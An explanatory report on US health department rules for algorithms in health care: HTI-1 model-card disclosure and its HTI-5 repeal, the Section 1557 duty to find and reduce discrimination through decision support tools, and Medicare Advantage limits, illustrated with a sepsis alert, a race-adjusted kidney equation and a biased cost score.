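# US health department rules on algorithms in health care: HTI-1, Section 1557 and Medicare Advantage

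## The department's powers over health care algorithms and its January 2025 AI plan

The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) is the federal department responsible for health care, public health and social services. Between April 2023 and April 2024 it issued three sets of rules that apply to algorithms in health care. Congress had passed no general law on the subject, so the department used its existing powers. It certifies health record software, enforces civil rights law against organisations that take federal health money, and sets the terms on which private insurers run Medicare plans. Medicare is the federal insurance programme for people over 65 and some younger disabled people. In January 2025 HHS also published a plan for AI across all its work, the *Strategic Plan for the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Health* (2025). President Trump revoked the order behind that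 plan ten days later. A rule of October 2026 repeals the disclosure duties for health record software from 28 December 2026.

### Three kinds of algorithm

Software in a hospital's electronic health record can use a patient's test results, vital signs and diagnoses to calculate a risk score, such as the chance that the patient will develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The developer fits the score to data on past patients. If those patients differ from the hospital's own, the score may be very inaccurate, and the nurse using it usually has no way to know whose data the developer used.

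A clinical formula can be much simpler, with no machine learning. Doctors estimate how well the kidneys work from a patient's age, sex and blood level of creatinine, a waste product. A widely used equation from 2009 also multiplied the result by 1.159 if the patient was Black, which raised the estimate by about 16%. Because a higher estimate indicates healthier kidneys, the adjustment could delay a referral to a specialist or a place on the transplant list. In 2021, two US kidney organisations recommended a version without race.

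Insurers also use predictions. An older patient who leaves hospital after a fall may need weeks of rehabilitation in a nursing home. Software can predict how many days the patient will need by comparing them with similar past cases, and the insurer can plan to stop paying after that. The prediction may be right on average but wrong for a patient who lives alone or catches an infection in the second week.

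### Who regulates what

Software companies, clinicians and insurers control different tools, which partly explains why different offices deal with them.

The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC, called ASTP/ONC for part of this period) runs the certification programme for health record software. The programme's rules bind the developer that submits a product, not the hospital that uses it. If a certified product breaks the rules, ONC can require the developer to correct it, suspend or withdraw its certification, and bar the developer from having other products certified.

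No law requires a company to seek a certificate, but its customers have a financial reason to buy certified systems. The HITECH Act of 2009 offered hospitals and doctors extra federal payments for using certified records, and later cut Medicare payments to those that did not. A developer that wants to sell to hospitals therefore has little choice but to seek a certificate. According to ONC's *Non-federal Acute Care Hospital Electronic Health Record Adoption* (2026), over 99% of acute care hospitals outside the federal government had a certified record system in 2024. Fifteen years earlier, fewer than 10% kept fully electronic records. By 2012, a year after the programme issued its first certificate, 91% had a certified system.

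That 99% counts record systems, not algorithms. Becker's Hospital Review's *Are hospitals actually using AI?* cites a federal figure that 71% of hospitals used predictive AI integrated with their records in 2024. The share was 86% among hospitals belonging to a larger system but only 37% among independent ones. Certification also has less influence outside hospitals and ordinary medical practices. HHS noted lower use of electronic records in mental health services and long-term care.

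The Office for Civil Rights (OCR) enforces Section 1557 of the 2010 Affordable Care Act, which forbids discrimination based on race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money. The section applies to hospitals, doctors' practices and insurers that use algorithms in these programmes, but generally not to developers that take no federal money. OCR first seeks a voluntary settlement. If that fails, HHS can cut off the organisation's federal funds or refer the case to the Justice Department.

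Under Medicare Advantage, the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS) pays private insurers to provide Medicare benefits. The rules bind the insurer as part of its contract, even when a contractor's software produces a prediction. CMS can fine the insurer, stop it from enrolling new members, or end the contract.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), also part of HHS, reviews the safety and effectiveness of software that counts as a medical device, which broadly means software that its maker intends for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. ONC certification involves no such assessment. But the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excluded a good deal of software from the definition of a device, including administrative tools and some decision support whose reasoning a clinician can check independently. HHS acknowledged the resulting gap in its plan, citing software that predicts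 which patients will miss appointments and the algorithms that insurers use for prior authorization (approval that an insurer requires before care). Tools like these may reach patients with no regulatory review, validation or testing.

The powers also overlap. ONC, the FDA and OCR may all have authority over a sepsis score inside a certified health record. When an insurer uses an algorithm to predict nursing home care, CMS oversees its effect on coverage and OCR has authority if it disadvantages a protected group, but there may be no government review before the insurer starts using it.

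### From the Medicare rule to the strategic plan

The sequence was short:

- **April 2023:** CMS issued a rule holding Medicare Advantage plans to Medicare's own coverage criteria.
- **30 October 2023:** President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on AI.
- **December 2023:** ONC released HTI-1, which required developers of certified records to disclose facts about predictive tools.
- **February 2024:** CMS told insurers that an algorithm may assist a coverage decision, but that the decision must rest on the individual patient's circumstances.
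- **April 2024:** OCR released its Section 1557 rule, with a duty to look for and reduce discrimination through decision support tools. That duty took effect on 1 May 2025.
- **10 December 2024:** CMS published a proposal for further limits on AI in Medicare Advantage.
- **1 January 2025:** HTI-1's disclosure duties began.
- **10 January 2025:** HHS released the strategic plan.

Biden's order, printed in the Federal Register (2023), gave HHS 90 days to create an AI task force, which then had a year to write a strategic plan on the responsible use of AI in health and human services, "possibly including regulatory action, as appropriate". The plan was to cover human oversight of AI output, monitoring of tools after release, checks for bias across population groups, privacy and security, documentation for local users, work with state and local agencies, and relief from paperwork.

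The order also gave HHS 180 days to start a strategy for judging the quality of health AI before and after it reaches the market. HHS had the same time to produce a plan on algorithms in state and local benefit programmes, which it published in April 2024. It had a year to set up a safety programme to record clinical errors caused by AI and to write a strategy for regulating AI in drug development. The order was looser on discrimination, requiring HHS only to "consider appropriate actions" to help providers understand and obey existing law.

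None of the three sets of rules was on the list. CMS had finished its Medicare rule six months before the order, and ONC and OCR had already published their proposals. All three also rest on statutes. That mattered in January 2025 because a president can revoke an executive order immediately, while a department normally has to propose the repeal of a regulation, take comments and publish a final rule.

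### What the January 2025 plan contained

HHS organised the almost 200-page plan around four goals: encouraging innovation and adoption, promoting trustworthy development and responsible use, widening access to the technology, and training a workforce able to use it. The department applied these goals to five areas: medical research, the development and safety of medical products, health care delivery, human services and public health. Separate chapters on cybersecurity and HHS's internal operations covered needs common to all five areas.

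The plan's chapter on health care delivery, which includes insurance, is the most relevant to the three sets of rules. It covers familiar concerns, such as tools trained on unrepresentative patients, and some less familiar ones. HHS warned that hospitals and insurers could compete by buying AI, hospitals to bill more and insurers to pay less, with patients bearing part of the cost. It also noted lawsuits and concern in Congress over insurers' use of algorithms to refuse prior authorization.

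To encourage adoption, HHS promised guidelines on privacy, clinicians' legal liability and the evidence developers need for Medicare to pay for a product. Payment was an obstacle, and by May 2024 CMS had created separate payment routes for at least eight AI devices, less than 5% of the AI products that the FDA had authorised. The department proposed regional technical assistance centres for clinics and hospitals with little money, but acknowledged that these would probably need extra funding. The workforce proposals were mostly training and public education.

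The proposals on trustworthy use went furthest. HHS said it would:

- increase enforcement of existing law, including the bans on discrimination and on denying medically necessary care that a plan covers;
- explore using federal programmes, including those that CMS runs, to require or encourage internal oversight of AI, possibly through regulations that oblige organisations to set up committees to review every AI tool they use;
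- look for ways to enforce minimum standards, for example through audits and corrective action plans;
- encourage independent audits of algorithms, and consider incentives for providers and insurers to disclose where they use AI and how well it performs.

Mandatory committees, which HHS undertook only to "explore," were potentially the strongest measure. Nearly every hospital depends on Medicare money, so a condition attached to that money would have applied even to hospitals that neither build software nor discriminate.

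The plan also divided the work among the department's offices. CMS would use payment and regulation to encourage responsible use by insurers and providers. The FDA would develop oversight of medical products in proportion to their risk, and ASTP/ONC would coordinate policy across the department. The plan gave OCR the task of "education on protecting individuals' rights", a milder role than the increased enforcement it promised elsewhere. It named no responsible office for most of its priorities in health care delivery, and dated them only as "near-term" or "long-term". The chapter on internal operations, however, gave the department's chief AI officer specific jobs in purchasing, pilot projects, monitoring and staff training.

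HHS's plan builds on HTI-1, pairing it with the National Institute of Standards and Technology's risk management framework and the FAVES principles for models (fair, appropriate, valid, effective and safe). HTI-1 required developers to supply "source attributes", the facts about a tool that certified software must show its users. HHS wanted to agree on standard measures for these attributes with industry, then encourage similar disclosure for tools outside health records. The plan treats Section 1557 and the Medicare guidance as existing law that HHS needed to explain and enforce. It also lists the December 2024 Medicare document as a rule that CMS had released, though it was only a proposal.

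The plan did not bind hospitals, insurers or developers. A disclaimer at the front states that it creates no rights or obligations for any member of the public and does not change or interpret FDA requirements. The American Hospital Association (2025) told its members that the plan had no immediate regulatory impact. Any legal duty the plan describes for an outside organisation comes from the rule it cites. HHS's own use of AI, however, had to follow instructions from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB), including extra safeguards for uses that could affect people's rights or safety.

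### After the revocation

On 20 January 2025 President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110. Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179, which told officials to review everything agencies had done under the revoked order and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with the new policy of American dominance in AI. The review covered the HHS plan, which the department had written to meet a deadline in the revoked order. *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Health Care* (December 2025), a Congressional Research Service briefing for Congress, describes the plan's release, the review and a general shift from limiting risk to rapid development and use, but it records no formal withdrawal of the plan. The plan seems to have lapsed without a specific end date.

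Its successor, HHS's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Strategy*, is dated 30 September 2025, but the department published it on 4 December. At 20 pages, it is about a tenth as long as the January plan, and most of it concerns HHS's own use of AI. Its five "pillars" are governance, shared computing infrastructure, workforce, research, and the modernisation of care and public health. The department reports that it gave all its staff access to ChatGPT, and it expected new uses of AI to grow by about 70% in the 2025 financial year, from 271 active or planned uses the year before. According to the American Hospital Association (2025), the department described the strategy as a first step, focused mainly on internal operations.

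In its later strategy, HHS does not mention the January plan or any of the three sets of rules, and it omits the proposals for outside audits, disclosure by insurers and mandatory committees. The department had discussed unequal treatment of patients in almost every chapter of the January plan, but the strategy's explicit references to civil rights concern how HHS buys its own AI. HHS wants the health sector to use AI more for decision support and for sorting patients by risk, and it suggests measuring success by results such as fewer deaths from sepsis.

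The later strategy retains parts of the earlier plan. Both use the same federal risk management framework, and under both the department keeps a public inventory of its AI uses and a board to govern them. The later strategy also requires testing before deployment, an impact assessment, independent review and monitoring for "high-impact" uses inside HHS, and the safe shutdown of any that fail to comply. According to the law firm Epstein Becker & Green, the department's date for having those practices in place is 3 April 2026. They apply only to HHS's own systems, so they do not cover a private hospital's sepsis score or an insurer's nursing home prediction.

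## HTI-1: disclosure for predictive tools in health records, and its repeal

HTI-1 deals with algorithms in a single certification criterion, 45 CFR 170.315(b)(11), on "decision support interventions" (DSI). It replaced a 2012 criterion that required record systems to support clinical prompts and show the source or citation behind them. HTI-1 extended this disclosure to software that learns from data, so that a hospital could look up the origins of a sepsis score much as a doctor can look up the guideline behind a drug warning.

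### Which tools the rule covered

HTI-1 defines a Predictive DSI as technology intended to support decisions using algorithms or models that derive relationships from training or example data and then produce an output such as a prediction, classification or recommendation. An evidence-based DSI follows rules that people wrote in advance. A tool counts as an evidence-based DSI only if the software actively presents it to users during their work to influence a patient's care.

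A tool's complexity doesn't affect whether it counts as predictive. In a guide for developers, ONC (2024) gave body mass index as an example of a tool that is not predictive, because its formula, weight divided by height squared, involves no training data. The SOFA index, a score of organ failure, is not predictive either, because experts set its rules by consensus. But an equation for kidney function probably is, because researchers fitted it to patient data, even though a doctor could work it out on a calculator. So is a large language model that drafts clinical notes, if it supports decisions about what to write. The definition has no threshold for risk, so it covers models that route patients' messages to the right person as well as models that predict suicide attempts.

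The main duties applied only to tools that the developer supplied as part of its certified product. ONC interpreted this to mean any tool, whoever built it, that the developer had explicitly offered its customers the technical means to use. If a developer included a start-up's sepsis score in its certified product, the developer had to provide the required information about the score. If a hospital bought the same score directly from the start-up, or built its own, HTI-1 did not require anyone to provide this information. The record system had to let the hospital switch the tool on and had to have fields where staff could enter the information, but the fields could stay empty.

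Unlike the final rule, the April 2023 proposal would have covered predictive tools that a record system merely enabled or connected to. ONC also proposed that the software should clearly indicate when information about another party's tool was missing, but dropped this from the final rule, according to Healthcare IT News' *ASTP finalizes just part of HTI-2*. Disclosure was therefore weakest for tools from companies outside the certification programme.

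### The 31 source attributes

The regulation text in ONC's *Decision support interventions* lists 31 source attributes for predictive tools, divided into nine groups. A developer could mark some of them as unavailable.

| Group | Attributes | Content | May be marked unavailable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Details and output | 4 | Developer, funding, what the tool produces and what type of output it is | None |
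| Purpose | 4 | Intended use, patients, users and role in the decision | None |
| Out-of-scope use | 2 | Tasks, situations and populations to avoid; known risks and limits | None |
| Development | 4 | Which patients the training data included or excluded, use of traits such as race and sex as inputs, how representative the data were, and their relevance to the intended setting | None |
| Fairness | 2 | Approach to fair output and to reducing bias | None |
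| External validation | 4 | Where the outside test took place, who ran it, on which patients and how | All 4 |
| Performance | 5 | Validity and fairness in data from the training source and in outside data; studies of effects on patients | 3: both outside results and the studies |
| Maintenance | 4 | How the developer monitors validity and fairness over time; results in local data | 2: both local results |
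| Updates | 2 | How often the developer updates the tool and corrects its performance | Both |

Eleven of the 31 could therefore be blank, including every result from patients outside the developer's own data. HTI-1 did not require developers to test their tools at another hospital, but they had to disclose when they had no such test.

Evidence-based tools had a shorter list of 13 attributes: the citation, the developer, the funding source, the release date, and the tool's use of nine kinds of patient data, such as race, language and date of birth.

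The developer had to write complete, current descriptions in plain language for any tool it supplied. The software had to make them available to "a limited set of identified users", which might not include everyone who saw the tool's score. Those users could also edit the descriptions and add attributes of their own. For example, a hospital that tested a sepsis score on its own patients could record the result beside the developer's figures. It could also record results for tools it had built or bought elsewhere.

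The disclosure requirements set no minimum standard of performance for predictive tools, and ONC wrote that they did not aim to approve the tools or guarantee their quality. A developer could disclose that its tool was inaccurate and still keep its certificate. Developers attested compliance with the criterion to the private body that certified their product, and as of May 2024 ONC had no test procedure for it.

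### Intervention risk management

In addition to its rules on source attributes, which describe a tool, HTI-1 required developers to apply three risk management practices to each predictive tool they supplied. They had to analyse risks to the tool's validity, reliability, robustness, fairness, intelligibility, safety, security and privacy, take steps to reduce the risks they found, and set policies and controls for how they acquired, managed and used data.

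The developer had to publish a summary of these practices and send the link to its certifying body before 31 December 2024. Patients and researchers could read the summary, whereas only selected users of the software could open the source attributes. But the summary gave only an outline of the practices, and the rule set no limit on acceptable risk.

The old criterion expired on 1 January 2025. From that date, a separate provision, 170.402(b)(4), also required developers to review and update the source attributes and risk management practices on an ongoing basis.

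### A sepsis alert, worked through

Epic, a large US developer of health record software, includes a sepsis model in its record system. The model was trained on data from past patients, so under HTI-1 it is a Predictive DSI that Epic must document.

In 2021 Wong and colleagues published an independent test of the model's first version in *JAMA Internal Medicine*. They examined 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of them. At a score of 6 or more, a threshold within the range that Epic recommended, the model raised an alert in 6,971 stays, of which 843 were sepsis cases. For every 1,000 admissions, that works out as:

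- 66 patients with sepsis, of whom the model caught 22 and missed 44;
- 181 patients with an alert, of whom 159 did not have sepsis.

The model's sensitivity (the share of sepsis cases it caught) was 33%, and its precision (the share of alerts that were right) was 12%. Staff would have had to assess about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis. The number of cases it caught overstates its benefit, because doctors had already given many of these patients antibiotics promptly. For every 1,000 admissions, the model flagged only about five patients with sepsis who had not received prompt treatment.

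Epic's own documentation reported much better performance, with an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance. Wong and colleagues measured 0.63. The Michigan result was not unusual, since external tests of the first version gave AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*.

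The attribute for validity in outside data would have warned a hospital by reporting the Michigan result, and the external validation group would have shown who ran the test and on which patients. A hospital's own count belonged under the attribute for local validity. All of these are among the 11 attributes that a developer could mark as unavailable. The required performance figures came from the same source as the training data, and such figures are the most likely to overstate how well a model works. A careful buyer might still have noticed a good internal score next to a blank for external validation and asked why.

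Another problem is that the regulation does not specify a statistic for "validity". A developer could report a good AUC and leave out the number of false alarms, which could still be high. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* tested Epic's second version on 227,091 hospital encounters in four US health systems and found AUCs between 0.82 and 0.92, far better than the Michigan figure. It also found low precision, a high burden of alerts and large differences between institutions, and recommended that each hospital test the model locally.

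Epic released that second version in November 2022, more than two years before the disclosure duties began, so HTI-1 came too late to expose the original model. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* explains that the second version trains on each hospital's own data, whereas the first applied the same fixed weights everywhere. For the second version, a general description from the developer is therefore less useful than local results. HTI-1 gave hospitals a place to record those results but did not require anyone to produce them.

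### How many hospitals test their tools

Nong and colleagues analysed a 2023 survey of 2,425 US hospitals in *Health Affairs* in January 2025. About 65% of the hospitals used predictive models, and 79% of those got models from the developer of their record system. Of the hospitals that used models, 61% had tested them for accuracy on their own patients, but only 44% had tested for bias. These figures are self-reported, and hospitals that reported testing may not have tested every model they used.

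The survey predates the disclosure duties, so it cannot show whether disclosure changed anything. It does suggest that HTI-1 was sensibly targeted, because most hospitals with predictive models got at least some of them from companies the rule covered, and many of those hospitals relied on the supplier's claims about the models.

Evidence on whether anyone read the disclosures is much thinner, and it became the centre of the argument over repeal.

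### What HTI-5 repeals

ONC proposed removing the requirements on 29 December 2025, less than a year after they began, and released the final rule, HTI-5, on 26 October 2026. *Department of Health and Human Services* (2026), a report to Congress by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), gives the rule's publication date as 28 October (91 Fed. Reg. 67916) and its effective date as 28 December, except for a few amendments that start on 1 January 2027. The HTI-1 requirements remain in the regulations until 28 December, just under two years after they began.

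The rule removes three paragraphs of the criterion, as Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, sets out:

- **Paragraph (iv)**, the lists of source attributes;
- **Paragraph (v)**, users' power to see and edit them;
- **Paragraph (vi)**, intervention risk management.

The repeal also removes the continuing duty to review and update, at 170.402(b)(4). Paragraph (iv) contained the 13 attributes for evidence-based tools as well, so the repeal removes a requirement that predates HTI-1, the 2012 requirement that software show the source behind a clinical prompt.

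The criterion itself remains, and certified software still has to support decision-making tools. ASTP/ONC (2025) proposed to keep the basic functions. Prompts must appear while a user is working in the system, selected staff must be able to switch on both evidence-based and predictive tools and configure them by role, and users must be able to send feedback on evidence-based prompts. The office also proposed to shorten the list of patient data that predictive tools must be able to draw on. Developers had complained about having to support every item in the federal standard, including telephone numbers, which hardly any clinical model would use.

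ONC dropped or postponed much of the rest of its plan. It had proposed to remove 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria and revise seven. The final rule removes 14, revises seven and postpones decisions on information blocking (practices that obstruct the exchange of health data), according to Vaidya's *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* (2026). In *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements*, Landi (2026) called the result significantly scaled back. ONC still repealed the model cards, although a large majority of the public comments on the repeal opposed it, according to *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), Nonalgorithmic's commentary on the final rule.

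### The dispute over who reads a model card

ONC's main argument for repeal was that source attributes appeared to go unused. Developers had told the office that most clinicians lack the time or the technical background to read them while treating patients. The proposal added that ONC had no publicly available evidence "that a single doctor, nurse, or administrator" had opened, recorded or changed one, and no evidence that the rule had led a hospital to remove a bad algorithm or test one locally. ONC concluded that its original assumption, that the information would help hospitals and clinicians decide whether to use a tool, "was incorrect".

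Some commenters replied that ONC was considering the wrong readers. As Nonalgorithmic summarises their point, the people who need a model card are the hospital's governance, purchasing and safety teams, who decide whether to install a tool and later check whether it works as the vendor promised. A nurse can benefit from the card without opening it.

The text of HTI-1 fits this reply fairly well. It required access for only a limited set of users, and many of the attributes, such as funding, training data and update schedules, are quite useful to a buyer but of little help at the bedside. ONC's complaint about missing evidence also included administrators, so it was not only about bedside use. But the department had encouraged the other reading when it announced the rule, saying that it would let "clinical users" assess the algorithms behind their decisions (HHS 2023).

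That evidence is weak. The criterion required software to collect feedback on evidence-based prompts, but it did not require anyone to count how often users opened a source attribute. Hospitals and developers would hold any such records, so ONC would not find them by looking for public evidence. The developers' letter that ONC cited on clinicians' lack of time was also too early to show much. It dates from April 2025, less than four months after the duties began, and a hospital may take longer than that to choose a tool, let alone study its effects. ONC could fairly say that the benefits were unproven, but it said that they were not being realised.

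For HTI-1, ONC had estimated that better sepsis models alone could save up to $3 billion over ten years, because informed hospitals would choose more sensitive ones. By the end of 2025, the office had found no research to support this. Less than one year of the ten-year forecast had passed, but the forecast also depended on hospitals reading the attributes, understanding them, and then being willing to replace a model that came with their record system.

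ONC had a better argument about unequal treatment. The EHR Association, which represents the record developers, had objected that the rule imposed strict duties on its members and none on the many other technology companies selling similar tools. ONC accepted that its authority did not extend to those companies. The January 2025 strategic plan had proposed to address this gap by encouraging disclosure where the rule did not apply. HTI-5 instead makes treatment equal by ending the duty for everyone. In its statement on the final rule, the EHR Association (2026) said it was pleased that ONC had adopted a number of its recommendations, but it did not single out the model cards.

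ONC also cited President Trump's order to review actions taken under Biden's AI order in the proposal, but conceded that it had proposed the disclosure duties more than six months before Biden signed his order. ONC opens the final rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), by tying the whole package to two other orders, on deregulation and competition, and says there that lower barriers to certification will give hospitals more products to choose from.

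ONC said safety was the responsibility of other regulators, namely the FDA and the office that enforces the nondiscrimination rule. But the FDA does not review many of these tools, and the nondiscrimination rule addresses unfair differences between groups of patients. A sepsis alert that misses two-thirds of cases in every group could therefore fall outside both regulators' oversight.

The $1.55 billion in savings often reported for the final rule covers the whole rule, including the 14 deleted criteria, most of which have nothing to do with AI. It is therefore not the cost of model cards. The figure is the present value, discounted at 7%, of net savings of $108.1 million a year, which ONC assumes will continue forever from 2027.

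After 28 December a hospital can still ask for everything on the list of 31, but it will have to do so in its contract with the supplier, as Nonalgorithmic recommends. Developers that have already written the descriptions may well maintain them for customers who insist. Large hospital systems have the staff to ask and the purchasing power to get an answer, but small independent hospitals often have neither and are also less likely to be able to test the tool themselves.

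## Section 1557: discrimination through patient care decision support tools

HTI-1 applies to the companies that make health record software, while the civil rights rule of April 2024 applies to the hospitals, doctors and insurers that use decision support tools. Its provision on algorithms, 45 CFR 92.210, bans discrimination through any tool that supports clinical decisions. It also requires users to look for tools that take a protected trait, such as race, as an input.

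The protected traits come from four older laws that Section 1557 cites: Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 (race, colour and national origin), Title IX of the Education Amendments of 1972 (sex), the Age Discrimination Act of 1975, and Section 504 of the Rehabilitation Act of 1973 (disability). Section 1557 also uses their enforcement procedures, so a change to the rules under one of these laws can raise doubts about Section 1557, as happened with Title VI in July 2026.

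### How the 2022 proposal changed

In August 2022 HHS proposed a single sentence banning discrimination through the use of "clinical algorithms" in decision-making. According to HHS's final rule, *Nondiscrimination in Health Programs and Activities* (2024), some commenters wanted the term to cover AI and administrative systems, while others wanted to confine it to flowcharts and clinical formulas to limit providers' liability. Providers objected that they do not design most of the algorithms they use, cannot audit them all, and could be liable for a bias they knew nothing about. Many commenters also asked HHS to add a duty to reduce the risk of discrimination, because the proposal contained only the ban.

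HHS kept the ban, replaced "clinical algorithms" with "patient care decision support tools", and added two duties for providers. The new term mostly put into the regulation what HHS had already described in its commentary on the proposal, but the duties were new. They specified what providers had to do and required only reasonable efforts.

HHS rejected requests to make providers send annual reports to OCR or tell patients which tools they use. HHS said that telling patients would be costly and that the tools change frequently. It also declined to create a safe harbour for providers that use a tool as its developer intended, or to hold developers strictly liable.

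### Which tools count

The definition of a patient care decision support tool covers "any automated or non-automated tool, mechanism, method, technology, or combination thereof" that a covered entity uses to support clinical decision-making. It includes every Predictive DSI under HTI-1 that a covered entity uses for that purpose, and many tools that HTI-1 left out, such as a hospital's own model, a paper flowchart or a medical device. FDA approval does not exempt a device, because the device can produce biased results in use that the FDA did not see in its review.

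The definition covers tools for prior authorization and for judging medical necessity. HHS reasoned that these tools directly affect the care patients receive, and it cited reports of Medicare Advantage insurers using an algorithm to refuse rehabilitation. A tool that an insurer uses to predict a nursing home stay is therefore subject to § 92.210 as well as to the Medicare rules.

Section 92.210 does not cover tools for billing, medical coding, fraud detection, scheduling, staffing or supplies unless they are connected with clinical decisions that affect patients. That connection can be hard to judge. HHS knew of research suggesting that scheduling software can lead to rushed care for poorer patients, and it asked for comments on whether to extend § 92.210 to such tools in a later rule.

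### The ban and the two duties

Paragraph (a), the general ban, took effect on 5 July 2024 and covers every tool within the definition, whatever its inputs. Section 1557 already forbade discrimination by any means, so the paragraph added little to the law, but it removed any doubt that the ban applies to software.

Paragraph (b) creates an ongoing duty to make reasonable efforts to identify tools "that employ input variables or factors that measure" a protected trait. The duty covers a tool's inputs, so a provider can comply without checking whether the results differ between groups.

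Paragraph (c) requires the provider to make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of discrimination from each tool it has identified under (b). Both duties began on 1 May 2025, 300 days after the ban took effect, although some summaries wrongly give the year as 2026.

OCR explained what it would count as reasonable in a letter of 10 January 2025, the day HHS released its strategic plan. In HHS's *Ensuring Nondiscrimination Through the Use of Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Technologies* (2025), the office lists five factors that it may weigh when it judges a provider's search under (b):

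- the provider's size and resources;
- what information was available when the provider used the tool;
- whether the provider used the tool as its developer intended, or adapted it;
- whether the developer had supplied information about its inputs or its potential for discrimination;
- whether the provider has a process for evaluating its tools.

Four of these were already in the commentary on the final rule, and the letter added the one on available information. Small practices have the same duties as large hospitals, but OCR expects less of them.

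The letter also lists many optional measures. A provider could ask vendors about inputs before buying, keep a register of tools, let staff override a result, audit tools in real use, or tell patients about the risky ones. Staff could also test whether a tool's output varies with the trait. For example, they could enter the same patient twice, changing only the recorded race, and compare the results.

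How much a provider must do under (c) depends partly on the trait. HHS regards race as "highly suspect", whereas age often has a sound clinical purpose. For a tool that uses age, the provider may only need to show that the evidence supports using it and that no discrimination results.

### A kidney equation and a cost score

The 2009 kidney equation is the clearest case. It estimates how much blood the kidneys filter, and a patient qualifies for the transplant waiting list at 20 or below. Suppose a white patient and a Black patient have the same age, sex and creatinine level, and the equation gives 18 for both before any adjustment for race. The white patient qualifies at 18. The equation multiplies the Black patient's figure by 1.159, which gives about 20.9, so this patient does not qualify. The Black patient has to wait until the disease is worse and the unadjusted figure has fallen to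 about 17.3 (20 divided by 1.159).

A hospital that withholds a referral because of the race adjustment risks breaking the ban in paragraph (a). Because race is an explicit input, the hospital should find the equation with even a brief search under paragraph (b). Paragraph (c) then requires it to act, most obviously by adopting the 2021 version without race. HHS did not ban the older equation outright, but a hospital that keeps it must make reasonable efforts to ensure that Black patients do not lose referrals, transplant listings or other services they would have received without the adjustment.

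The old equation was also an easy target because its replacement was almost four years old when the duties began. The national transplant network had already approved corrections in December 2022 to the waiting times of patients whom the old equation had delayed.

In the second case, the algorithm did not use race as an input. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer et al., 2019) examines a commercial score that health systems used to choose patients for extra help with complex conditions. The score predicted patients' future health costs as a stand-in for their need for care. But the health system spends less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, so Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. Correcting this would have raised the Black share of patients chosen for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

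Because the software never uses race, a search for racial inputs would miss this score, and entering the same patient twice with a different race would produce the same score. HHS cited the study but decided that providers need not look for every tool whose inputs measure a trait indirectly, because there are too many indirect measures. It advised caution with tools already known to use them. The law firm DLA Piper (2024) pointed out that such measures account for much of the bias in health care AI.

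There may be a way round this, because scores of this kind commonly use age and sex, which is enough to bring them under (b). Paragraph (c) refers to the risk of discrimination from the tool's use, without limiting it to the trait used as an input. Read literally, the rule might require a hospital to deal with racial bias in a score because the score uses age. HHS's explanation fits this reading less well, since it ties the effort required to the particular input and the tool's purpose.

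OCR has not focused strictly on inputs, however. In its letter, it cites the pulse oximeter, a clip that estimates blood oxygen by shining light through a finger, as a tool that may call for efforts to reduce risk. Pulse oximeters do not use race as an input, but they can overestimate oxygen in patients with darker skin and so delay their treatment. The example makes good medical sense but is hard to derive from the wording of (b) and (c).

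That leaves the ban in (a) as the surest basis for a complaint about the cost score. HHS wrote that Section 1557 prohibits "proxy discrimination", but the score does not fit that term perfectly, because the developer used cost as a proxy for need, not race. A complaint would probably have to rely on disparate impact, which means showing discrimination through unequal effects on a protected group, without proof of intent. It would need evidence of those effects, which many hospitals do not collect.

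The rule's focus on inputs gives developers an incentive to delete race from a model. A hospital is then less likely to examine the model for racial bias, even if its results remain unequal.

### What a provider can be expected to know

Some commenters called the proposed rule too vague, and the final rule only partly fixes this. A hospital can tell quite easily what OCR expects for the kidney equation. For a commercial model with hundreds of inputs, it has five factors, a list of suggestions and OCR's promise to judge each case on its facts. There is no safe harbour, so the hospital cannot be sure in advance that it has done enough. A fixed checklist would have been more predictable, but it probably would not have suited both large hospitals and two-doctor practices.

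The search under (b) is also broad, because age and sex are inputs to a great many clinical tools. A hospital that follows the text closely will list a large share of the tools it uses. Making this list may be the most useful effect of the rule, because a hospital has to know which tools it has before it can test them.

The complaint that providers depend on developers is harder to answer. HHS acknowledged that developers may not ordinarily share details of a tool's design and training data, and it did not require providers to obtain them. A provider that has reason to suspect a problem should consult public sources or ask the developer, but § 92.210 does not give the provider power to compel an answer.

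Public sources on published formulas are quite good. HHS had named tools in eight areas of medicine, including formulas that estimate the risk of heart failure, the chance of a safe vaginal birth after a caesarean, and lung function. It also cited an online database by Visweswaran and colleagues (2023), who found 39 risk calculators that use race or ethnicity, 15 drugs with race-based recommendations and six laboratory tests with race-based normal ranges. A hospital can check its own tools against such a list in an afternoon.

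Hospitals can struggle to find out which variables a proprietary model uses, and HHS relied on HTI-1 to address this. It expected the two rules to work "in tandem", because the source attributes would tell a hospital whether a tool in its record system used race, sex or age. From 28 December 2026, developers no longer have to supply those attributes. Hospitals must still search for tools that use such variables, but they lose one of their best sources of information. The repeal may also lower the standard for that search. OCR considers what the developer told the provider when it decides whether a search was reasonable, so a hospital whose supplier disclosed little would have a better excuse for missing something.

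### Enforcement

Patients seldom know that a tool affected their care, which makes it hard for them to complain. Some commenters made this point when they asked for mandatory notices, and others asked OCR to look for problems itself. HHS promised to investigate complaints and to conduct compliance reviews on its own initiative.

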